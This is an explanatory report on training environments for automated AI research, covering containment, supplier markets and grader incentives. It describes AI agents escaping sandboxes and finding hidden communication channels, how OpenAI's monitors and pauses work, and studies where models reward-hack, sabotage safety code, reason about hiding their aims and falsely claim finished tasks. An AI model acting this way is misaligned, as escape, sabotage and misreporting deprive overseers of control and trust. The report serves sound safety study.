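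The monitoring system detected the escape within 15 minutes, and a person soon began to review it. But the automatic stop failed, and OpenAI cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. A builder therefore has to test both whether an alert goes off and whether it stops the run.

Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions against outside organizations, including some US government websites. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that this prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

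Long tasks make containment harder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work. The model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered, and OpenAI notes that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of entire attempts before allowing limited use again. Research agents that work for hours will probably need the same kind of monitoring, because individually harmless commands can add up to an escape.

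### What OpenAI paused and changed

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and had kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

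OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and redesigned its networks so that one compromised component can't open a path to the internet by itself. It also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If an alert suggests that the agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If the September alert was of this kind, the response took about five times as long as the 30 minutes allowed.

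This monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in tokens per task, that would be $480, more than twice the cost of the $200 review in the earlier example. A laboratory pays this every time it trains on the task, but pays only once to repair a loophole.

After the September escape, OpenAI paused frontier training again and didn't resume until 1 October. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks of an activity, and the practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wants such documentation to be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, although it acknowledges that the arguments can't yet be as rigorous as in those industries.

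The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that a safety case would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Several of the requirements concern environments directly:

- agents search for flawed training environments and repair them;
- the laboratory tracks whether a model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them;
- nobody can alter the records of what agents did;
- a run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

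Another team member would look for gaps in the argument and write a dissenting report. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and security and the chief scientist, could each veto the run.

The proposal responds to the right failures, but an automatic stop can fail, as the one in September did. The people who hold the vetoes also work for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify the argument, but an outsider with the power to stop a run would be a stronger check.

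### Training without the internet

In October, OpenAI announced that it trains its frontier models without live internet access. Agents practise browsing and searching in an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The offline world already existed in September, when the agent found a way out of it.

OpenAI then had teams of its most capable models attack the improved set-up. They found ways to escape from virtual machines, the simulated computers that isolate agents, and a hidden way for separate agents to communicate. OpenAI says they found no route to the internet that was easy to exploit without its monitors noticing, which doesn't rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect. OpenAI had kept connections to some logging and authentication services, and Business Standard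 reports that the models found vulnerabilities in almost all of them. OpenAI has made repairs, but Diario TI reports that outside evaluators haven't verified all of them.

By November, OpenAI had concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models. It therefore combines isolation with monitoring and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. It plans to keep training offline until its safeguards improve, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company hasn't explained what improvements would be enough.

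Isolation also makes research work harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an OpenAI security engineer who said that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them. He doubted that this would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. OpenAI's approach avoids much of that burden by keeping some connections, but its agents found weaknesses in those connections. Anthropic began restricting internet access for its newest models two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI isn't acting alone.

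A stored copy of the web also lets the builder of a research task remove the answers. Replica gives agents internet access and forbids them to look up the original paper. With a stored copy, the builder could instead leave out that paper and any code that implements it. But the builder would have to predict which papers, datasets and software an agent might legitimately need, since every rollout would fail if an essential dataset were missing.

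## Building in-house or buying from suppliers

A laboratory can have its own staff write each grader, test it for exploits, set the difficulty and secure the sandbox, or it can pay a supplier to do part of this work. Suppliers mostly sell environments for coding and office work, and nearly all public figures on prices and revenue are for those environments. There is much less evidence about environments for research tasks, which laboratories have particular reasons to build themselves.

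### What suppliers sell

A buyer can pay for the workspace alone. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the AI and chip industries, puts the usual price of a copied website at about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, and at that price each hundred would cost about $2 million. The buyer pays once and can reuse the copy for later models. Better copies of complicated products cost far more. One person Barber and Denain interviewed mentioned about $300,000 for a copy of the chat program Slack.

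Several interviewees put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. A price of $20,000, mentioned for especially complex software-engineering tasks, is possible but rare, according to one founder. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. A researcher at one of the newer, smaller laboratories had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, which would buy 300 to 500 tasks at $1,000 each.

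Some suppliers mainly provide people. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which previously sold human-labelled data, now also sell environments. They can staff a large project faster than a laboratory could hire. Their doctors, lawyers or engineers write the tasks, expected solutions and rubrics, usually on contracts of at least three months. Other companies sell tools. HUD, for example, packages existing software in a container so that an agent can operate it and many copies can run at once.

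All these prices come from anonymous interviews or SemiAnalysis's own research, and none is specific to machine-learning research. Research tasks probably cost more to make than ordinary coding tasks, because a software project usually has tests that can serve as much of the grader, while a paper on a new training method does not. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that uses such tests to turn proposed code changes from GitHub into tasks. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before it and passed after it, and if the change broke nothing that had worked before. Of the 450,000 changes it started with, 21,336, or about 5%, became tasks.

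### How the market grew in 2025

Mechanize, which made the estimate of $2,400 in compute per task, started in April 2025. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced that it would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for the "full automation of the economy". The founders noted that US workers earn about $18 trillion a year. They bet that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary jobs rather than from "geniuses in a data center", so automating AI research was not their main target.

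In June, the same three founders proposed a method they called replication training, in which the agent copies software rather than replicating papers as in the tasks described earlier. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) describe a task as a detailed specification plus a reference implementation, which is a working version of the program. The agent has to write a program that behaves identically. For a command-line tool that encrypts files, for instance, the grader could run both programs on 1,000 files and compare the outputs.

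This avoids some of the hardest problems of paper replication. The reference program produces the correct answer for any input the grader tries, so grading needs no judge and doesn't depend on whether an original finding was true. The supply is also large, since much software is available online.

The founders thought reinforcement learning would need that supply. They estimated that DeepSeek-R1 had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which a person working day and night would need about six years to solve at five minutes each. Using 1,000 times as much compute, roughly what a leading laboratory uses to train a model to predict text, would require enough tasks to fill about 6,000 years of such work, which they rounded up to 10,000. The calculation assumes that future training repeats each task as many times as DeepSeek did, and Barnett and colleagues concede that they have little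 data on this.

They also concede that good tests take a lot of engineering, that exact copying is rare in everyday software work, and that the method probably won't teach high-level management or planning outside software. The last limit matters most for an automated researcher. Copying a program rewards careful reading, precision and recovery from mistakes over a long project. These skills help with rebuilding a paper's method, but an agent copying a program never has to decide which experiment would settle a question, because the specification already contains the answer.

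Scale AI had been one of the laboratories' largest data suppliers, with revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024 according to Kourabi and Patel. After Meta invested in the company in mid-2025, several other laboratories mostly stopped using it and looked for other suppliers, because they didn't want Meta to see which data they were asking for. *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025) names Google and OpenAI among the customers it lost.

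In August, Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub, where anyone can publish an environment or use one. Çelebi says it is aimed at smaller developers, who can also rent computing power from Prime Intellect. The company has offered bounties for environments it wants, including versions of the NanoGPT speedrun.

In September, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report doesn't establish that Anthropic spent the money, though later coverage sometimes called the discussion a plan. By then, Surge had created a separate organization for environments, and Mercor was building them for coding, healthcare and law. Sherwin Wu of OpenAI still saw a shortage of start-ups that could keep up with the laboratories' changing needs.

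By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and focused on one to three customers.

### Funding and takeovers in 2026

Investors continued to back these companies in 2026. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that the $40 million came from two rounds, the later one led by Wing VC. Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms, with large codebases, support tickets, email and chat threads. Citing one unnamed person, Palazzolo of The Information wrote that Fleet, which copies popular office software, was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of around $750 million.

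The most detailed claims come from Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds environments for financial work and announced $30 million in new funding on 1 October. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Fortune that the company was profitable and that four of the five leading closed-source US laboratories were paying customers. He put annualized revenue in the mid-eight figures, which would be roughly $5 million per employee. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) attributes these figures to Wu and cites no independent check.

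Wu also estimates that his environments have to become about twice as complex every six to eight months to remain useful for frontier models, which would be an increase of 8 to 16 times over two years. A company that sells new environments benefits if customers believe this, but it makes sense that tasks must get harder as models pass more of them. A copied website or shared workspace can remain useful for several generations of models, but the tasks inside it become too easy much sooner, so a laboratory gains little by stockpiling tasks years ahead.

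Several suppliers lost some or all of their independence. In February, Mercor bought Sepal AI, which made training data, benchmarks and environments (Orrick, *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI*, 2026). In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, which had raised $43 million a few months earlier. Mercor's experts write tasks and rubrics, while Deeptune builds the simulated applications where agents carry out the tasks. Mercor (2026) argued that agents fail at entry-level work because they haven't practised in realistic workplaces.

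Mercor's annual recurring revenue was $2 billion in June, up from $1 billion a year earlier, according to Lazarus (2026), *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. Foody, Mercor's founder, claims that the company leads the market for environments, but the revenue figure can't confirm this because it also includes income from supplying experts for other work.

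Google's deal with Mechanize was different. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* reports that Google would hire some of the staff and get a non-exclusive licence to the technology. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) adds that Mechanize would remain a separate company and keep ownership of what it had built. In August, Business Insider reported talks worth more than $1.5 billion, citing four unnamed people. Mechanize had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million earlier that year.

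The deal was complete by 12 September. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had joined Google DeepMind, and that Mechanize would continue under a new chief executive. It gives only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks, so the final price is uncertain. Google seems to have paid mainly for the people, which suggests that it valued the skill of building environments more than any fixed collection of them.

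Common formats make it easier to replace a supplier that is acquired. If suppliers use OpenEnv or Harbor's task format, a laboratory can connect a new supplier's products without rewriting its training software. But these formats standardize only the connection, so an environment with a broken grader still returns wrong scores through OpenEnv without raising an error.

### Who sells machine-learning research tasks

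Few suppliers publicly offer research tasks. The table covers the four companies with the clearest connection to them.

| Company | Main business | Evidence that it supplies machine-learning research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Model | Environments for research and engineering problems | Strong, but from its own job advertisements |
| Prime Intellect | Public hub, training software and computing power | Speedrun environments and bounties for more |
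| Scale AI | Training data and environments | Published RSI-Forge, but no evidence that it sells the results |
| Mechanize | Software-engineering environments | None found in its public descriptions |

Preference Model has raised $16 million in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its founders previously worked on Anthropic's data team. The company aims to automate machine-learning research engineering, starting with environments, according to its job listing *Machine Learning Engineer, RL Environments* (2026). It wants applicants who can turn papers into tasks, and it lists expertise in fast GPU code and in how large models train and run. The company says it works with leading laboratories but doesn't name them.

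Prime Intellect is more like a marketplace than a contractor. In *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Sequoia Capital's interview with two Prime Intellect leaders, the host says the company helps customers train their own agents. A small laboratory could start with the public speedrun environments at little cost, but its competitors could use the same ones, and a later model may already have been trained on solutions to them.

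Scale AI's RSI-Forge pipeline produced few machine-learning environments. According to Shao, the company wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments. It gave no breakdown by subject, so the figure shows demand for environments in general.

Mechanize's best-known test, GBA Eval, gives a coding agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld game console. This is close to replication training, because the agent must reproduce an existing machine's behavior. The task requires long and careful engineering but doesn't involve a research question. An agent trained on such projects might well write better experiment code.

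The most direct evidence of demand concerns Google DeepMind. Kourabi and Patel report that individual research teams there choose what to buy and have been interested in coding and computer use, "particularly ML related environments and tasks". This doesn't show how much Google spends, and the category may include routine machine-learning engineering. Preference Model's job advertisement, *RL Environment Reviewer*, also suggests demand. The company was hiring someone to maintain standards while it grew from hundreds to thousands of tasks per month, though expected growth is weaker evidence than sales.

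### How the laboratories buy

Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic buys from more than a dozen companies, probably to encourage competition and bring prices down. They say it is often a new supplier's first customer, and that it sometimes signs an exclusive contract and advises the supplier on how to build environments. They believe Anthropic manages this many suppliers by using a platform it has built and by requiring particular sandbox frameworks in most fields.

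OpenAI is believed to buy from fewer suppliers but spend more on data overall. It is also hiring its own team to produce human data, which would reduce its dependence on companies such as Surge and Mercor. xAI has employed its own tutors since it started. Google's decentralized buying lets researchers choose the environments they will use, although two teams could pay for similar tasks.

Laboratories also use what they buy in different ways. A founder told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories more often want transcripts for supervised fine-tuning, because a large reinforcement-learning system is hard to build. These buyers need a capable model to produce good attempts at the tasks, but they can tolerate tasks that are too easy or too hard for their own model. Kourabi and Patel also think Surge sells to the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai, while Chinese investors try to establish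 cheaper suppliers at home.

People who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have personally invested in the supplier Bespoke Labs, and according to Wu, individual researchers from the same three companies have invested in another supplier, Halluminate. These investments are weak evidence of quality. The investors may know better than most outsiders which products are good, but a researcher who owns shares in a supplier and also helps to choose suppliers has a conflict of interest. A laboratory could require researchers to disclose such holdings and exclude those who have them from choosing suppliers.

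### Why a laboratory might build its own

Secrecy is a strong reason to build in-house when the tasks concern AI research. A supplier that is asked for 500 tasks on one kind of optimizer learns what the laboratory thinks will matter next. An exclusive contract stops the supplier from selling those tasks to anyone else, but its staff still know what the laboratory asked for and can use what they learned on their next project.

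A supplier's ownership can also change, as Scale AI's customers found. A laboratory that bought from Mechanize in early 2026 now has a supplier whose former leaders work for Google. A contract could let the buyer leave and have its material deleted if a competitor takes a stake in the supplier, but people who had worked with the material would still remember it.

Hackers can also steal a supplier's data. In March 2026, hackers exploited a weakness in LiteLLM, a widely used software library, to copy an estimated four terabytes from Mercor. A class action alleges that the stolen data included passport scans and internal records. Mercor said only a very limited part of the sensitive information was affected, and there is no public evidence that the hackers took customers' training tasks. Foody says every frontier lab has since bought more from Mercor. Lazarus wonders whether this reflects loyalty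 or a lack of alternatives at that scale.

Building in-house also avoids the supplier's margin. One founder reported "substantially more in-housing" as laboratories expanded their data teams. This saves money only if the laboratory's own staff can do the work as cheaply as the supplier, and its researchers are expensive.

I think the best reason to build research tasks in-house is that the laboratory can draw on its own past experiments. Its staff know which changes to a training script failed, which bugs delayed work by a week and which small-scale results didn't hold on a larger model. Each of these could become a task with a known outcome that isn't in any paper, so a supplier working from published papers can't make it.

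Experts on AI research are also best placed to recognize when a simplified task has lost the hard part of the problem. In reviews of RSI-Forge, this was one of the qualities that experts judged more strictly than models did. Outside suppliers have the advantage in fields where a laboratory employs few specialists, and in work that needs many people. A laboratory could sensibly design the instructions and graders for core research tasks in-house, and buy sandboxes, office software, tasks in other sciences and some of the attacks on finished graders.

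### An illustrative budget for 1,000 tasks

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The interviewees didn't specify whether their per-task prices were for exclusive or non-exclusive deals. In the table, the usual range of $200 to $2,000 per task is assumed to be for non-exclusive deals.

| Price per task | 1,000 non-exclusive tasks | 1,000 exclusive tasks |
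|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200,000 | $0.8–1 million |
| $1,000 | $1 million | $4–5 million |
| $2,000 | $2 million | $8–10 million |

At the rare price of $20,000, even non-exclusive tasks would cost $20 million.

If the laboratory rejects a fifth of the tasks it receives, it needs 1,250 deliveries to get 1,000 usable tasks. At $1,000 per task, the purchase costs $1 million if the supplier charges only for accepted tasks. Reviewing all 1,250 at $200 each adds $250,000. Running ten trial rollouts per task, at Mechanize's figure of $7.50 in tokens per rollout, adds about $94,000. The total is about $1.34 million, or $4.84 million if the tasks are exclusive at 4.5 times the price, plus the cost of any experiments that need a GPU.

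Mechanize estimates that training on the tasks would cost another $2.4 million in tokens. That is more than the buyer would spend to buy and check the tasks if the purchase were non-exclusive, and about half the price of the tasks if it were exclusive.

A laboratory can instead pay its own engineers to build tasks. Çelebi reports that Mechanize offered salaries of up to $500,000, or $250 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, if each task took 40 hours, 1,000 tasks would occupy 20 engineers for a year and cost $10 million, about the same as buying exclusive tasks at the top of the usual price range. If an automated pipeline cut the work to eight hours of checking and repair per task, four engineers could produce the same number for $2 million. The number of expert hours per task therefore affects the cost more than whether the experts work for the laboratory or for a supplier.

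The same arithmetic is a reason to be wary of cheap research tasks. At $250 per hour, $2,000 pays for eight hours of work and $200 for 48 minutes, with nothing left for the supplier's other costs or profit. Each PaperBench rubric took weeks to develop. A supplier that sells a research task for $2,000 must be using cheaper labour, automating most of the work or selling the task several times. None of these makes the task bad, but the buyer should find out which applies.

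Exclusivity also looks expensive. If most suppliers have one to three customers, few could earn four or five times a task's price by selling it to all of them. The premium for exclusivity therefore probably covers keeping rivals out as well as the supplier's lost sales. It may be worth paying for tasks that reveal a research plan. But exclusivity protects very little when a task is based on a well-known public paper, because a competitor could make a similar one with its own pipeline.

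### Acceptance checks for a buyer

Counting delivered tasks is easy, so a contract should specify what counts as a usable one. For research tasks, a buyer could require the following before it pays:

- A reference solution beats the starting solution on the buyer's own machines, and someone who hasn't seen it can do so from the instructions alone.
- The buyer's model, in the buyer's harness, produces both good and bad attempts within an agreed number of rollouts.
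- Repeated runs of one solution differ by much less than the improvement the task rewards.
- The grader passes the audit described in the previous section, with cheats that the supplier didn't choose.
- Every rollout starts clean, runs without undeclared internet access and stops at its limits.
- The supplier lists the source of each task, its licence and any overlap with public benchmarks.

With the list of sources, the buyer can see how many tasks are variants based on the same paper and remove tasks related to its held-out tests. The supplier should also hand over its records of earlier attacks on the grader and the repairs that followed.

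Blind solves are too expensive to run on every research task, so the buyer can run them on a random sample chosen after delivery. If 5% of a batch of 1,000 tasks is unsound, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad task. At $1,000 per thorough review, the sample costs $60,000, compared with $1 million for the whole batch. Even if all 60 are sound, up to about 50 tasks in the batch could plausibly be bad. The buyer can therefore use the sample to decide whether to accept the batch, but has to run the cheaper automatic checks on every task.

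The supplier shouldn't choose the sample, and the reviewers shouldn't work for the people who wrote the tasks. The buyer also needs to find out how the tasks were written. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure paid contractors aren't simply using language models. Model-written tasks can be useful, as the automated pipelines show, but a buyer who pays for an expert's judgement should get it. Reviewers can ask the contractor to explain why a shortcut fails or why a baseline is reasonable, which is difficult for someone who hasn't understood the task.

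Some faults will appear only in training. The buyer could therefore train briefly on a few dozen tasks before accepting a large batch, and test the resulting model on tasks from another source. The contract should also require the supplier to fix faults that emerge later. A 90-day warranty would be of little use if the buyer first trains on the tasks after four months.

### How payment per task rewards volume

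Preference Model warns that a task with a weak grader is worse than no task at all, because it teaches the model to cheat. Its advertisement for engineers also requires them to "meet throughput expectations". Careful checking is hard to sustain at the volume the company was planning for. Reviewing 1,000 tasks a month would take about six full-time reviewers at one hour per task, and 25 at four hours. The company may well manage both to check tasks carefully and to meet its throughput expectations, and the advertisements don't reveal whether it charges or pays by the task.

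Paying per task makes this pressure worse. Suppose a buyer pays $1,000 for each task it accepts. Careful tasks cost the supplier $800 each to build and are always sound, while hasty ones cost $300 each and are sound half the time. If the buyer accepts everything, the supplier makes a profit of $200 on each careful task and $700 on each hasty one.

Now suppose the buyer detects 60% of the unsound tasks and refuses to pay for them. A hasty task still earns the supplier $400 on average, twice as much as a careful one, and 29% of the tasks the buyer accepts are unsound. Even perfect detection would only reduce the profit on a hasty task to $200, the same as on a careful one. With a charge of K dollars for each unsound task that the buyer finds, and a detection rate of d, the average profit on a hasty task is

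700 − 0.5 × d × (1,000 + K)

At 60% detection, the charge has to exceed about $667 before careful work pays better. Reputation can have a similar effect if the supplier expects to lose future contracts over bad tasks. This works best when the buyer keeps records by supplier and by individual author and can move its business elsewhere.

The contract could also hold back part of the price until the laboratory has trained on the tasks, because training exposes faults that a review misses. This is hard on a supplier with fewer than 20 employees, which has to pay its staff in the meantime, and the laboratory would have to share enough of its results to justify withholding the money. If the laboratory paid for the team's time instead, the supplier would have no reason to rush, but it would also have much less reason to finish. For difficult research tasks, it would be reasonable to combine a fixed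 monthly fee for a small number of tasks with a bonus for those that hold up under attack and in training.

A buyer could pay a supplier based on how much its tasks improve a trained model. The supplier would then have a reason to make its tasks resemble the test used to measure that improvement, so the buyer would have to keep the test secret and replace it regularly.

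## What training in these environments teaches an automated researcher to do

Reward shapes what a model learns, much as payment shapes what a supplier builds. This suggests an argument about what an automated researcher will end up doing well:

1. Training makes whatever scores well more likely.
2. Builders include a task only if a grader can score it cheaply and soon.
3. The model therefore practises research that produces measurable results quickly.
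4. It gets little practice at choosing problems, reporting that an idea failed, or studying safety properties that nobody can measure well.

If the argument holds, automation would speed up some research much more than the rest. Researchers trying to make models more capable usually have a benchmark to improve, but those studying whether a model is safe often don't, because nobody can give a dangerous model real power and count how often it misuses that power. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes this contrast central to its case against relying on automated safety research.

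### What the screening leaves out

There is good evidence that tasks are screened selectively. RSI-Forge, for example, requires a metric that a deterministic script can compute, and only about a fifth of the papers that Wang, Yi and colleagues screened met all their criteria. But tasks without such a metric also get through, since judges use rubrics to score replications and research plans.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear criteria and experts agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though hardly anyone can define exactly what makes it show one. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. A judge built to agree with people can extend training to the easy kind, but on the hard kind it would reproduce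 their mistakes.

These environments also exclude work whose value takes too long to judge. Even a 12-hour rollout is short compared with the months or years it can take to learn whether a research question was worth asking. Agents do practise a smaller version of choosing a question when they decide which experiment to run next, and *Scientist World* trained a model to propose better ideas for a given problem, but in both cases someone else had already decided that the problem was worth the effort.

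Screening removes negative results more directly. Builders reject a task if nobody can beat the starting solution, and set it aside if every rollout fails. This makes sense for GRPO, but the model then rarely trains on tasks where the right conclusion is that the idea doesn't work. If the reward depends only on improvement, an agent that carefully establishes that no improvement is possible gets the same reward as one that does nothing.

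Current models behave badly when success is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. An environment that never rewards a model for reporting that a task can't be done does nothing to train this behaviour out, though these figures don't show that training environments caused it.

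A builder could fix part of this with tasks that ask whether a proposed change to a training script helps, after running each comparison often enough to know the answer. If half the changes help and the grader rewards only the correct conclusion, an agent that always claims success scores 50%. To do better, it has to run an experiment large enough to detect the difference and accept the result. The builder only has to do the repeated runs once and can reuse the answer in every rollout.

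### What reward reinforces and what a model aims at

A model trained on measurable results won't necessarily aim for them. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward is a signal that changes a model's weights, not necessarily something the trained model pursues. The training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to a high score, whether or not they included any thought about the score.

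Suppose three models attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, one trying to find a better optimizer, one to follow the instructions, and one to get the highest number from the grader. If the grader is sound, all three may submit the same script and get the same advantage, so training can't favour one motive over another. The models differ only when their motives lead to different actions, such as when the grader has a loophole or the model later works on a question with no grader.

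The argument from gradability is therefore stronger as a claim about skill than about motive. A model that has trained on thousands of benchmarks may be poor at judging which problems matter but still care about them. Turner's point also doesn't mean that a model's motives will be good. If a model gets its rewards by studying and bypassing the grader, training strengthens that way of thinking.

### When cheating spread to other behaviour

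In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through further training on synthetic documents or through the prompt. One trick was to end the test program early with a code that signals success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing ones they knew to be vulnerable.

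The model learned to cheat, as expected. Its behaviour also got worse in ways that the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, for instance by deliberately writing a weak detector for reward hacking. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses.

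Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Three other measures did help:

- stopping the cheating, by closing the loopholes or penalizing their use;
- making the safety training more varied, so that it also covered agent tasks;
- telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting.

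With inoculation prompting, where the instructions permit cheating, the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This supports Turner's distinction, because the grader rewarded the same conduct with or without permission, yet the model learned something different. One explanation is that cheating trains a general willingness to break rules only when it goes against the instructions.

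The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose vulnerable environments, so the experiments show that this spread can happen, but not how often it does in normal training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common mitigations can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. A builder who relies on inoculation prompting should therefore test the model in settings unlike the training prompts. The builder should also still repair the graders, because a model rewarded for a permitted shortcut doesn't learn the skill the task was meant to teach.

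### Two research questions without a grader

The claim about skill needs evidence from research that nobody has reduced to a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent had to write a publishable paper on one of these questions, with six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and web access. One of the original researchers then reviewed the result like a conference submission.

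One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data make the predictions less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People only had to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6.

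Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents went wrong later. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on weak tests, and never changed course in its remaining 110 hours. It concluded that no signal inside the model could provide a better alarm. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few signals doesn't rule out the rest. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

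These results complicate the prediction about negative results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the data didn't support them. So the agents were willing to report failure but didn't do enough work to establish it. This may be partly because they had to submit a paper and couldn't answer that they had found nothing worth publishing.

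Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same faults. This agent found more realistic data, but it used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate at scale.

The study covered only two questions, and newer models may do better. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the core team also disclose that they had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is close. The team released the reviews and logs it could make public. Still, reviewers and agents agreed on many of the papers' weaknesses, so hostile reviewing probably doesn't explain the rejections.

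The study doesn't report which environments Opus 4.8 had trained in. The agent's combination of strong engineering and poor judgement about evidence matches the gradability argument's prediction, but it could also come from long tasks overloading the agent's memory, or from a lack of examples of how researchers abandon a project.

### Ten alignment failures with a score

Opus 4.8 did much better on a different kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

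Five agents work on one failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method, applies it to the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and gets a score. A shared leaderboard lets the agents build on one another's results. The score combines three to five public benchmarks. For each of them, a program calculates how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method closes:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

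If a model behaves well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The final score is the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.40. One that closes 80%, 20% and 20% has the same ordinary average but scores only 0.32, and one that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by improving results on only the easiest benchmark.

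For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They improved almost every result in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The failures became less frequent but didn't disappear.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On the seven failures these ideas covered, the best agent method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

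In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the model scored 65% in the simulated conversations. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Both scores cover only the ten chosen failures, so they don't show that 60 hours of automated work can nearly replace the full training.

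### What made the ten failures gradable

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
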